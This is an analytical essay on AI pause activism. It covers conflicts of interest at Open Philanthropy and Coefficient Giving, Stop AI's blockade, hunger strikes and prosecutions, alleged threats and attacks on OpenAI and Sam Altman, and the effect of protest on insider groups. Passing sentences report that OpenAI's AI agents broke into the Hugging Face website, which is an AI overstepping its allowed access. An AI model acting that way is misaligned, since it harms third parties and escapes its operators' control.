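GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures* describe a period when Daniela Amodei sat on the board of GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, while GiveWell's chief executive sat on Open Philanthropy's board. She recused herself from GiveWell decisions about two people who help choose some of Anthropic's directors. None of this concerned protest, but it shows how closely connected the organizations' leaders were.

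### What happened to Moskovitz's shares

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Tuna told Forbes that they wanted any large return to go to philanthropy and wanted to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The stake drew criticism again in September 2026. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports that Moskovitz replied that the shares were "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive since 2023, added that the shares had not literally gone to his organization.

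This is a good answer to the charge that Moskovitz will get richer if Anthropic does well. But a foundation that holds Anthropic shares can give away more if the share price rises, and a worldwide halt to AI development would probably lower it. This financial interest may even be harder to resist than a private one, because the money could pay for malaria prevention.

Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million in November 2025 and later put it at no more than 0.8% of the company. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. At that price, a 0.8% stake would be worth $12 billion, more than the $10.1 billion in assets on Good Ventures' latest available tax filing, though the true figure may be far lower.

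But the transfer came after the decision Elmore describes. In 2023 the couple still owned the shares, and Karnofsky's wife was already Anthropic's president. Elmore doesn't say who at Open Philanthropy made the decision or whether that person had any tie to the company.

### Tallinn and the new donors

Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn as tech founders who fund research into whether advanced AI could threaten humanity. Tallinn invested in Anthropic and in DeepMind, which is now part of Google. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* still listed him as an Anthropic investor just before the company went public. Anthropic's prospectus names only its largest outside shareholders, so it doesn't show what his stake is worth. According to a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tallinn has other people make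 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant decisions because of this conflict of interest.

Anthropic's staff are also about to become major donors. The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which KSL values at $112 billion at the public offering price. About half of employees are in a programme that matches the shares they pledge to charity, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’ fund* (2026). Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

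Much of this money may pass through Coefficient Giving. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, calls it "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and expects it to be one of the two main vehicles for the new AI fortunes. Berger told him, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," and said that companies shouldn't necessarily regulate themselves.

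Still, an organization that hopes to advise Anthropic's employees on their giving has a reason not to pay for marches on the company's office. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, says in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that nonprofits "tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is". She was warning that other causes could be neglected, but the same pressure could affect a grantmaker. That pressure probably had little effect in 2023, when Anthropic's staff had far less to give, but it could matter much more from 2027.

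### Disclosures and recusals

Coefficient Giving requires everyone who investigates or recommends grants to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that might cause a conflict. The list includes relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and professional mentors, and staff must update it at least once a year. Lawyers then recommend a remedy, such as telling the other approvers about the conflict, bringing in an independent reviewer, or having the grantmaker withdraw. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, and the policy generally discourages them from joining nonprofit boards such as OpenAI's, which Karnofsky joined.

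Outsiders can't check most of this. Open Philanthropy used to publish its staff's relevant relationships, but in August 2017, the year of its OpenAI grant, it generally stopped and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives the privacy of staff and grantees as one reason. A critic later asked Karnofsky how he would handle transparency after that change, and he spoke about his own conduct but didn't promise to bring back the public disclosures.

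The rules also work better for approvals than for refusals. If a grantmaker wants to fund a friend's charity, the conflict is obvious and a colleague can take over. A pause group might have no friends or relatives at the funder, but its success could hurt a company in which someone there has an interest. A reviewer would have to think of that connection to see the conflict. The policy tells grantmakers to alert their managers at the start of an investigation, so a proposal that staff reject in an early conversation might never reach that step.

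Rules for staff also don't address the donors' own ties to AI companies. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes that Good Ventures has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient Giving. A grantmaker with no Anthropic shares could still know that the main donor had some. Recusal can solve that problem only if another donor makes the decision.

### Muehlhauser's list

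In late 2024, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy said that its staff and grantees were free to criticize AI companies. When some readers doubted that they often did, he replied with a colleague's list of examples of such criticism, which he called a convenience sample.

Oliver Habryka questioned some of the names. Two of the critics wrote for Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox. Muehlhauser agreed that Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect and that including the two writers was a mistake. Habryka also doubted that someone at the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, should be included. Muehlhauser kept that name because Open Philanthropy had funded the centre before, and Habryka accepted this.

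The corrected list is decent evidence that grantees could attack AI companies in public without losing their funding. But it is a convenience sample, so it can't show how many other grantees kept quiet. Criticizing a company's safety record is also different from asking it to stop building more powerful models, as pause groups do, because a critic may still want the company to exist.

Habryka drew a similar distinction earlier in 2024. He thought Open Philanthropy no longer minded criticism of OpenAI, because relations had collapsed after OpenAI's board briefly fired Sam Altman. He considered it "slightly risky" for a grantee to criticise Anthropic, especially by saying that the company was harmful or should stop. He called his account speculative. Although he was an unusually hostile critic, he did not treat company ties as the main problem, and he thought Open Philanthropy's caution about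 its reputation did more damage elsewhere.

### Would Open Philanthropy have refused anyway?

Elmore wrote that she "now" knew why Open Philanthropy had refused to fund her, but she cited no document or witness. She argued mainly from the funder's ties to AI companies and from the refusal's convenience for Anthropic.

The ties and the refusal could have a common cause, though. Moskovitz and Tuna backed OpenAI and Anthropic when both companies stressed safety. Someone who believes that humanity's best chance is a careful company at the front of the race has reason both to invest in that company and to oppose a pause that would stop it. They would "want Anthropic to win" even if they owned no shares in it.

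Tuna's public views fit this explanation fairly well. She compares AI to nuclear power, which she says the United States regulated almost out of existence in response to early accidents. She thinks more thoughtful rules at the start could have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation. She also wants companies and countries to coordinate, which is part of what PauseAI wants. But a donor who regrets what happened to nuclear power might well reject a halt to AI, regardless of what shares she owned.

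In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass used the same investment to support nearly the opposite accusation. He claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic stake helped to fund journalism that spreads fear of AI, along with a supposedly independent evaluator that gives Anthropic good reviews. His post drew nearly 5 million views, and Protos, which reported on it, said it had not checked whether the claims were true. Bass uses the stake to explain why the network funds warnings about AI, while Elmore uses it to explain why the network won't fund a pause. Both theories could be true, since a warning might help Anthropic's image while a pause would hurt its business. But the stake is weak evidence about any one decision, because it can be used to explain such different ones.

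A funder's refusal to support a pause group is only weak evidence that its ties to AI companies decided the matter if it also had other reasons to say no. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone starts with a 30% belief that the ties would have been decisive for Open Philanthropy. If they were, it would refuse a pause group 90% of the time. If they weren't, it might still refuse 70% of the time because it preferred research to advocacy for particular policies. Learning of a refusal should then raise that person's belief from 30% to about 36%.

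### Industry-linked money for protest

Some people with ties to AI companies have funded protest. Elmore lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs, among the funders of PauseAI US. Tallinn has invested in Anthropic, so the grant suggests that such an investment isn't enough to make a donor block pause activism.

The grant is weaker evidence about Tallinn's own judgement, because others make the fund's decisions. One forum commenter presumed that he could veto a grant. If so, he chose not to veto one to a group whose central demand could cost him a lot of money. If he has no veto, the grant suggests that delegating decisions can protect against conflicts of interest. Another commenter, who supports a pause, doubted that it does, and suspected that the people Tallinn appoints favour the industry more than they realize.

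Pull the Plug's anonymous backer is reportedly an AI industry insider, and Formosa Deportiva reports that tech insiders fund several campaigns against faster AI development. Pull the Plug's targets have included industry dinners and a conference with speakers from OpenAI and Amazon, where a member stood on a chair to denounce the industry.

So someone who works in AI can still fund fairly confrontational protest. But nobody outside the group can tell whether the donor works for one of its targets or for a competitor. The donor also has less to lose than a large foundation does, because anonymity protects the donor's job and the donor has no other grantees that an angry company could shut out.

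In April 2026, Fortune described the Future of Life Institute as PauseAI's largest single funder. Moskovitz and Tuna had given the institute $1 million about a decade earlier, long before PauseAI existed, so the gift is weak evidence of what they think of protest.

These examples show that money from AI doesn't always stop a funder from supporting protest. But Elmore's accusation is only about Open Philanthropy, a funder with unusually close ties to one company, so other funders' grants can't disprove it.

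### Friends, jobs and access

Ties to AI companies can influence a grantmaker who owns no shares and never lies. A reader discussing the Open Philanthropy employee's move to Anthropic argued that even honourable people rationalize when a situation is ambiguous. It is rarely obvious whether a particular choice makes an AI catastrophe more likely, so a grantmaker can find a respectable argument for whichever choice is more comfortable.

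Friendship is probably the most common source of that comfort, because it is harder to believe that a company is reckless when your friends work there. People who work at funders, safety groups and AI companies often know one another through effective altruism. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

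Three of those Anthropic employees were recruiters. Elmore says effective altruism has become a matter of "working at an AI lab or wishing you could work at an AI lab". That is unfair to the many members who work on poverty or animal welfare, and several told her so. But a young grantmaker who hopes to work at Anthropic might be reluctant to recommend a group that pickets it. Karnofsky's move shows that people do go from funders to AI companies, but not that he had the job in mind when he made earlier decisions.

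Access to the companies matters too, because safety researchers often need to see a company's newest models or internal records, or talk to its staff. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, says it takes no money from AI companies, but they give it substantial free use of their models. In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to let METR see internal transcripts and talk to employees for eight weeks. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to analyse how its AI agents had broken into the Hugging Face website that July. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

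A funder might therefore avoid protest groups so that its research grantees keep their access to AI companies. That fear of backlash could be public-spirited, but the decision would also benefit the companies. Elmore's two explanations, loyalty to Anthropic and fear of losing access to the industry, overlap here, and a grantmaker might struggle to say which one applied.

One critic of Open Philanthropy's policy work thought "a bias toward trusting labs" had led it to support voluntary safety commitments by the companies. The critic acknowledged that Open Philanthropy's staff might simply be less certain that AI would end badly. Elmore's supporters can reasonably answer that spending years among company employees helps make them less certain, though PauseAI's staff also spend their days with people who agree with them.

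### Evidence that would separate bias from disagreement

Better evidence could come from comparisons in which a company tie changes and the merits of the proposal don't:

- **Different targets.** Two equally capable groups ask for money to hold the same kind of lawful march, one outside OpenAI and one outside Anthropic. A funder that sincerely thinks marches are useless should reject both. If it funds only the march on OpenAI, loyalty to Anthropic becomes a likelier explanation.
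- **Different reviewers.** Grantmakers with and without personal ties to AI companies score the same applications separately. A consistent gap would suggest that the ties matter, although people who already trust the companies may also be more likely to make friends there.
- **Views before the ties.** Notes from before the 2021 investment show what Open Philanthropy's staff thought about slowing AI down. If they already opposed it for the same reasons, the shares can't have created that opinion.
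- **Reasons written at the time.** Internal emails from 2023 mention either the group's weak plan or the likely reaction of friends at Anthropic. Reasons that staff recorded before anyone accused them are more trustworthy than explanations they gave afterwards.
- **Changed facts.** A funder says that it would reconsider if a pause group had competent managers and larger crowds. The group achieves both. If the funder then produces a new objection each time, its original reasons probably weren't the real ones.

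Coefficient Giving could compare past scores from reviewers with and without ties to AI companies while keeping those relationships private. It already holds the disclosure lists, so its lawyers could sort the scores and release only the averages. Pause groups alone would provide too few applications for a reliable answer, but the comparison could include every proposal that would restrict what AI companies may build.

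## What happened when AI activists turned to disruption or made threats?

Since 2025, a few AI activists have broken the law, and others have allegedly threatened or attempted violence. If radicals were going to damage the reputation of AI safety as a whole, these cases should have done it. News coverage shows whom journalists and critics blamed, which could be one person, that person's group, the campaign for a pause, or everyone who warns about AI. It can't show what officials privately concluded.

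### Stop AI and the chained door

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI, according to Farahn Morgan (2026), who interviewed Reichstadter for the magazine UnHerd. Both wanted to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI forbids. In *Pause AI and Stop AI*, Goldman (2026) quotes Holly Elmore of PauseAI US as saying, "I kicked them out." They then founded Stop AI, which demands a permanent international ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

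PauseAI US says it has not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI began. But Transformer reports that Kirchner helped organize a PauseAI protest in 2024. Both statements can be true if the protest came before Stop AI began, but a journalist could still use it to link the two groups.

On February 22, 2025, Stop AI members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* reports that OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters they could continue on the public pavement nearby. They refused, and police arrested three of them, including Reichstadter.

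That same month, a Stop AI protester jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference, called the speaker a murderer, and then insulted the audience. The speaker chaired the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Stop AI has also attacked Eliezer Yudkowsky online, and one of its most prominent supporters, the writer Émile Torres, has called effective altruism "sort of a cult."

This hostility should make guilt by association less likely. In the Austrian climate experiment, moderates gained from a radical flank when they distanced themselves from it, and here the radicals distanced themselves from the moderates. But the people in that conference hall already knew the difference between Stop AI and an AI safety think tank, while an official who only read about a chained door would not have known that the protesters despised the think tanks too.

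### The hunger strikes

In September 2025 Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic for 30 days, taking only water, electrolytes and vitamins. On the first day he delivered a letter to the desk of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking him to stop developing the technology and help end the race. Michaël Trazzi made a narrower request outside Google DeepMind in London. He wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say he would release no more frontier models if the other labs also stopped, Thubron reports in *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices*. Neither company responded, according to Morgan.

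Trazzi told Transformer that a small, brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him, and that pressuring a company means coming every day and "actually being annoying." But a hunger strike barely disrupts anyone except the striker. The London strikers also had similar backgrounds to many insiders. The magazine Dazed reports that Trazzi had worked on AI safety research and that his fellow striker, Denys Sheremet, had studied for a master's degree in AI.

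Thubron explained the strikers' demands and quoted their reasons, which most newspapers weren't doing for Just Stop Oil by 2023. But he introduced Reichstadter as Stop AI's founder without mentioning that, by Morgan's account, Reichstadter had left the group in August amid internal disputes and so was fasting on his own behalf. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* later attributed the strike to a Stop AI member. Stop AI probably didn't mind being credited with a hunger strike, but two months later it was also linked to a former member whose behavior frightened people.

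### A subpoena and a trial

Stop AI hoped to turn the prosecution over the blockade into publicity. In November 2025, Sam Altman was on stage in a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr when someone from the public defender's office jumped up and served him with a subpoena. Stop AI claimed credit and said the trial would be the first in which a jury heard about the threat of extinction.

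Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified before the jury for Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher and Stop AI organizer. She argued that the blockade had been necessary because AI could cause a catastrophe. The jury rejected that argument and convicted her in June 2026 of trespassing and interfering with a business, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business* (2026). It also found her guilty of unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Her lawyer told Gazetteer SF that the judge then dismissed the interference charge on free speech grounds.

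Kaufmyn received a 14-day sentence, expected to serve seven days, and reported to jail on August 14. San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can endanger public safety "as a means to an end." She was criticizing people who break the law at protests, and her criticism would have applied equally to a climate group.

Some experts spoke in support of Kaufmyn. Russell said she had stood up for her beliefs and was "being punished." NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* reports that David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who founded a group to inform and organize the public, said she might go down in history as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk." NDTV and IBTimes UK also described a letter in which more than 1,000 AI researchers warned about the technology. IBTimes UK added that researchers who shared her position did not necessarily endorse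 her tactics.

Both outlets drew on reporting by the Guardian, so their coverage is closer to one sympathetic story than two. Still, it is almost the opposite of what funders feared. The protester's lawbreaking gave respected researchers a chance to repeat their warnings, and neither article blamed the researchers for the padlock.

### The OpenAI lockdown

The case of Sam Kirchner was much more frightening. Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, in autumn 2025 and began to talk about harms other than extinction. Kirchner, apparently frustrated by the change, stormed out of a planning meeting that November. He later returned and asked for access to the group's money, but the group refused.

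The most serious claims about what followed come from other people. In *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist*, Jacobine (2025) reposts a Wired report describing a police scanner recording.

| Allegation about Kirchner | Who made it | Reasons for caution |
|---|---|---|
| He hit Hall several times in the head and said "the non-violence ship has sailed for me" | Hall, as reported by Morgan | Kirchner has given no public account, though Morgan says he apologized |
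| He tried to get weapons | Stop AI, in a statement, and a police scanner recording | The recording alleges only that he may have bought some |
| He threatened to "murder people" at OpenAI's offices | People who called the police, according to Goldman | Stop AI members say they know of no specific threat |

Shortly before 4 a.m. on November 21, Kirchner posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI. Later that day, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place, to take off their badges when they left the building, and to avoid clothes with the company's logo. Kirchner missed a court date and was still missing in April 2026. None of the reports on these events describes an attack by him.

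Stop AI expelled Kirchner, said it had warned the authorities and AI companies, and named him publicly the next day, which is most of what anyone could ask of a group in its position. But Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* quotes an OpenAI employee's message to colleagues that still described the threat as coming from someone "from StopAI." His expulsion presumably made little difference to an employee hiding in an office.

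Groups he had never led were soon associated with him too. Wired's report, reproduced in the forum post *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices*, listed Stop AI, No AGI and PauseAI as groups whose supporters had demonstrated outside AI companies. The list was accurate, but it introduced some readers to PauseAI in a story about a man who might be armed.

Other writers blamed warnings of AI doom, which PauseAI and many insider groups also make. Techdirt, for example, titled its article *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. The forum post *Some key events described in the Atlantic article* quotes The Atlantic's observation that the story had started a worried conversation about "the AI-safety movement as a whole." Even Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, asked people to stop claiming that AI might kill everyone by 2027.

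PauseAI said it had no affiliation with Kirchner or Stop AI. Its code of conduct already banned violence and required members to obey the law. The newsletter Transformer published a guide explaining how the groups differed, and clarified the article when PauseAI supporters complained that it had labelled them "anti-AI." That is encouraging for groups trying to distance themselves from more radical ones, though a specialist newsletter has more reason than a general newspaper to get such details right.

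The lockdown also changed Stop AI. Some members of Extinction Rebellion began mentoring the group on building a healthier internal culture. Stop AI's last public event of 2025 was a vigil at San Francisco City Hall, where members prayed for the lives of people who work at AI companies.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports prosecutors' allegations that he threw a petrol bomb at the gate of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home at about 4 a.m., then went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. He was carrying a document that warned of "our impending extinction" and advocated killing the heads of AI companies.

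Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. His lawyer said he had been in a mental health crisis and had publicly advocated peaceful measures against AI, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). In July a judge set the date of his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), so the case had not yet gone to trial.

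He seems to have had only weak ties to activist groups. PauseAI said he had joined its public chat server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act." PauseAI banned him after the attack, according to Artvoice's *Daniel Moreno-Gama Was Arrested Outside OpenAI*. He had also joined Stop AI's online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he got a firm yes and never posted again.

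In that exchange, the rule kept talk of violence off the forum, but it couldn't restrain someone who left. Stop AI likewise lost whatever influence it had over Kirchner when it expelled him. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organizing matters more after such an attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do." The critic Nirit Weiss-Blatt believes that constant talk of extinction can radicalize anxious young people. Both views are plausible, and the cases of two troubled men are too few to settle the question.

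Groups well outside Stop AI felt they had to respond. FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* reports that the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI condemned the attack, and that Altman wrote that fear about AI was justified but people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics." In that passage, Altman did not take an unusually good opportunity to call peaceful campaigners dangerous, though his call to de-escalate "rhetoric" could apply to almost anyone who warns loudly about AI.

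News outlets varied in how well they distinguished between the groups. The Associated Press report on the not guilty plea mentioned neither PauseAI nor Stop AI. Artvoice ran a lurid headline but called PauseAI a "legitimate advocacy organization." Goldman's headline described PauseAI and Stop AI as groups "facing questions after the attack," although her article explained the differences well. Even Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that Elmore was "never advocating violence."

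By October the distinction between peaceful and violent activists was less clear. A Guardian article reprinted by Formosa Deportiva described Kaufmyn's blockade and then said that "another protester" had thrown a petrol bomb at Altman's house. That phrase puts Kaufmyn, a retired teacher who sat in front of a door, in the same category as a man accused of attempted murder.

Elmore was flying to Washington to prepare for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened, and she faced questions about it when she landed. She said PauseAI US had been "really smeared." The attack took up her time and lost her goodwill among some reporters' audiences, but in her account she didn't mention losing a donor or having a meeting cancelled.

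### Violence with other motives

Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, while he and his eight-year-old son slept. The attacker left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS." Gibson had supported a $500 million data centre that residents opposed because of its water and energy use and its pollution. Police had arrested nobody by late October, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026).

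In September vandals smashed windows at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and at a nearby software company, and left graffiti that read "burn the data centers." *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) linked the vandalism to public anxiety about an "AI doomsday," though the slogan doesn't mention extinction. Far-left or anarchist groups also claimed responsibility for attacks on infrastructure in France and Germany.

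AI companies have received many threats that have little to do with a pause. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name and allegedly threatened to skin employees' children as punishment for what he called a theft. Some incidents may not concern AI at all. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* reports that, days after the petrol bomb, someone fired a gun from a car near Altman's home and police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge.

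The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, examined the Indianapolis shooting and the attack on Altman's home. According to Exame, it concluded that opposition to AI could become a new motive for terrorism but found no link between the attackers and no coordinated campaign. Anyone who groups these attacks as "anti-AI violence" could easily hold AI safety responsible for a dispute about a local water supply. Insider groups can't prevent that mistake by refusing to work with PauseAI, because PauseAI had nothing to do with the dispute either.

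### Pull the Plug and the new disruptions

Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* that 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August 2026 before they were forcibly removed. "Storming" is a strong word for this sit-in.

Pull the Plug's disruptions in London have been milder still. In September a member stood up during a panel at an event on the future of AI and spoke until staff removed her. According to the Turkish report *Londra'da yapay zeka etkinliği, Pull the Plug eylemiyle kesintiye uğradı*, she said people were afraid of a 10% chance that AI would destroy everyone within a decade, and of data centres causing drought. A video of the speech received 153,000 likes on Instagram, and the Washington Post covered it. In October four members planned to disrupt a hotel dinner where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia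 was speaking. One of them, a bartender who had never taken direct action before, filmed while two others unfurled a banner and shouted.

Journalists generally noticed that Pull the Plug's tactics set it apart. In Croatia, srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* explained that the group, unlike other campaigns, favours direct action. But it also said the group was fighting for a ban on AI, when the group actually demands citizens' assemblies. Coverage obscured Just Stop Oil's demand in much the same way.

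Maxime Fournes of PauseAI worries that direct action gives AI companies "a golden opportunity" to call activists criminals and turn the public against the whole movement. PauseAI's recruitment doesn't yet support this worry. Volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, then reached 681 in the week Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quit and warned that AI could kill everyone. That surge came within weeks of Kaufmyn's jailing and in the same month as the attack on Mila. Alarming news about AI probably caused most of the surge, so the disruption may still have put some people off, but not enough to stop PauseAI from growing.

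## Did AI pause protests damage insider groups' standing with policymakers?

PauseAI's recruitment shows how part of the public reacted to AI protest, but funders worried more about officials. If protests lowered officials' opinion of insider groups, the harm could have become visible in four ways:

- Officials stop meeting an insider group that they used to meet.
- An insider group loses a formal role, such as a seat on an advisory body.
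- Opponents of a bill cite protesters as a reason to reject it.
- People who work for officials or insider groups say in interviews that protests cost a group its standing.

There seems to be no clear public example of any of these harms. This absence is weaker evidence against the kinds of harm that were less likely to become public.

### Looking for the harm

Politicians who use protesters against a bill do it in public, because they want voters to hear it. Joly and Borbáth, for example, found parliamentary speeches in which right-wing German parties used Last Generation to discredit their rivals. Nobody seems to have published a similar search of British or American debates for mentions of PauseAI or Stop AI, though it would take little work. The closest example is probably the San Francisco district attorney's criticism of the blockade at OpenAI, but she was attacking lawbreaking, not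 a bill or a policy group.

Insider groups have lost ground with governments, but usually for reasons that officials stated or that were obvious at the time. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order along with much else that Biden had done. In Britain, Peter Kyle said during the 2024 election campaign that he would require leading AI companies to share their safety tests. He became technology secretary, but TIME reported that by February 2025 the government had delayed its plans to regulate AI to align better with the Trump administration. PauseAI's London protests at that point drew a few dozen people at most, so they probably didn't cause the delay.

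The White House has also rejected much of what both wings want. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* reports that White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said at a summit in India in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI." That position rules out both a pause treaty and milder international agreements that protesters have not marched for.

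Refused meetings are much harder to detect. An official who no longer wants to meet a think tank can claim to be busy, and the think tank may never learn the real reason. If it does, it has little incentive to publicize its loss of access. Funders might hear about such cases privately, so some of them could have had better evidence for their fear than is publicly available.

A private complaint would most likely surface in interviews and forum arguments. The government relations worker's warning about federal policy work came closest to one, but it was about publicity about donors, not protests. Holly Elmore's complaint about smears after the attack on Sam Altman's home was about PauseAI US itself.

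The lack of known cases is therefore stronger evidence against some kinds of harm than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is 40% confident that protests led politicians to openly use the protesters against an insider group's bill. Such a case would probably become known, say 90% of the time, so hearing of none should lower their confidence to about 6%. If they are also 40% confident that protests led officials to quietly drop an insider group, and such a case would become known only 25% of the time, hearing of none should lower their confidence only to about 33%.

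### No experiment on AI protest

A survey experiment could measure unreported harm to insider groups' standing, because it can compare officials' answers without asking anyone to admit to snubbing a group. No such experiment on AI protest seems to have been published. *Go Mobilize*, which drew lessons for AI from the campaign against genetically modified crops, noted in 2023 that nobody had done significant research on whether AI protests work.

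Researchers have since studied what to tell people about AI, which is a different question. In March 2026, Social Change Lab ran a randomized trial in which 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post, reports that human extinction mobilized people least, scoring 14 out of 100, and calls this consistent with the turnout of around 300 at PauseAI's largest march.

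The trial's result should worry PauseAI, whose main argument is about extinction, but it isn't evidence of backlash. Readers who won't join a campaign against extinction may still think well of the people who do. Turnout is a poor check on the trial because it depends on organizers and publicity as well as the message.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues for a similar change of emphasis. It uses survey data from five countries to identify two groups who respond well to everyday concerns about AI, such as jobs and mental health, and who are more likely to take part in civic action. The paper predicts that campaigns on these concerns will create "policy demand" for measures that also reduce larger risks. If it is right, a movement could create political pressure that insider groups can use, but the paper doesn't test how politicians react to the people applying that pressure.

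Leuschner's experiments with local politicians show that a direct test is feasible. Half of a sample of about 1,000 politicians could read a news report about a lawful pause march, and the other half a report on something unrelated. All of them would then read the same proposal from an AI think tank and say whether they would meet with the group. A study of that size would have about a 60% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14, the size that Simpson and colleagues found among the public, and nearly a 90% chance of detecting one of 0.2. Local councillors seldom deal with frontier AI, and people don't always do what they say they would, but the study would still address the funders' worry more directly than any evidence now available.

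### The letter to Demis Hassabis

Without an experiment, the best evidence is how politicians have treated PauseAI itself. In August 2025, PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed by 60 British parliamentarians from several parties.

The letter accused Google of breaking a promise. At an international summit in 2024, Google and other companies had pledged to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to explain whether outside bodies had helped test them. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it published no details of its safety tests. A document with a brief section on safety appeared 22 days later, and a fuller version took more than a month. The letter asked Google to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to name its outside testers.

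TIME and Fortune also reported on the letter, so PauseAI isn't the only source for this. TIME saw the letter before it was published and quoted one signatory, Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), in Fortune, quoted another, the former defence secretary Des Browne. Google told both outlets that it was keeping its commitments.

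Croft, a bishop, and Browne, a former defence secretary, are roughly the kind of people whom funders expected protest to put off. Yet both signed PauseAI's letter and spoke to journalists about it, even though the group had demonstrated in London earlier that summer. But Croft, Browne and Beeban Kidron, the other signatory TIME named, all sat in the House of Lords, whose members don't face elections, so they had less to fear than most politicians.

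PauseAI UK's members emailed their own MPs as constituents and asked them to sign, according to *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Because this was organizing without protest, it is better evidence that PauseAI's protests hadn't made lawmakers unwilling to work with it than that the protests helped.

The letter also asked for much less than PauseAI wants. A politician could sign it while considering a worldwide pause absurd, because it only asked Google to keep a promise it had already made. The 60 who signed are only about 4% of the two houses of Parliament. Some of the others may have refused because of who was asking, and they had no reason to announce it.

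The protest group's letter seems, if anything, to have helped the insiders, because it contributed to a disclosure that think tanks could use in their briefings. The letter complained that Google wouldn't confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the insiders' main achievements, had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had earlier failed to answer a journalist's question about this. When TIME reported on the letter, Google said it had shared the model with the institute, but only after releasing it to the public.

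### Inside and outside the European Parliament

PauseAI's conference at the European Parliament on February 23, 2026 is a stricter test because the programme included a street protest. PauseAI advertised a demonstration in the square outside that afternoon as the "culminating event" of its stay in Brussels, and counted about 100 participants.

Eight of the Parliament's 720 members attended the conference, PauseAI says, along with aides and journalists. Its report at the time names four of them:

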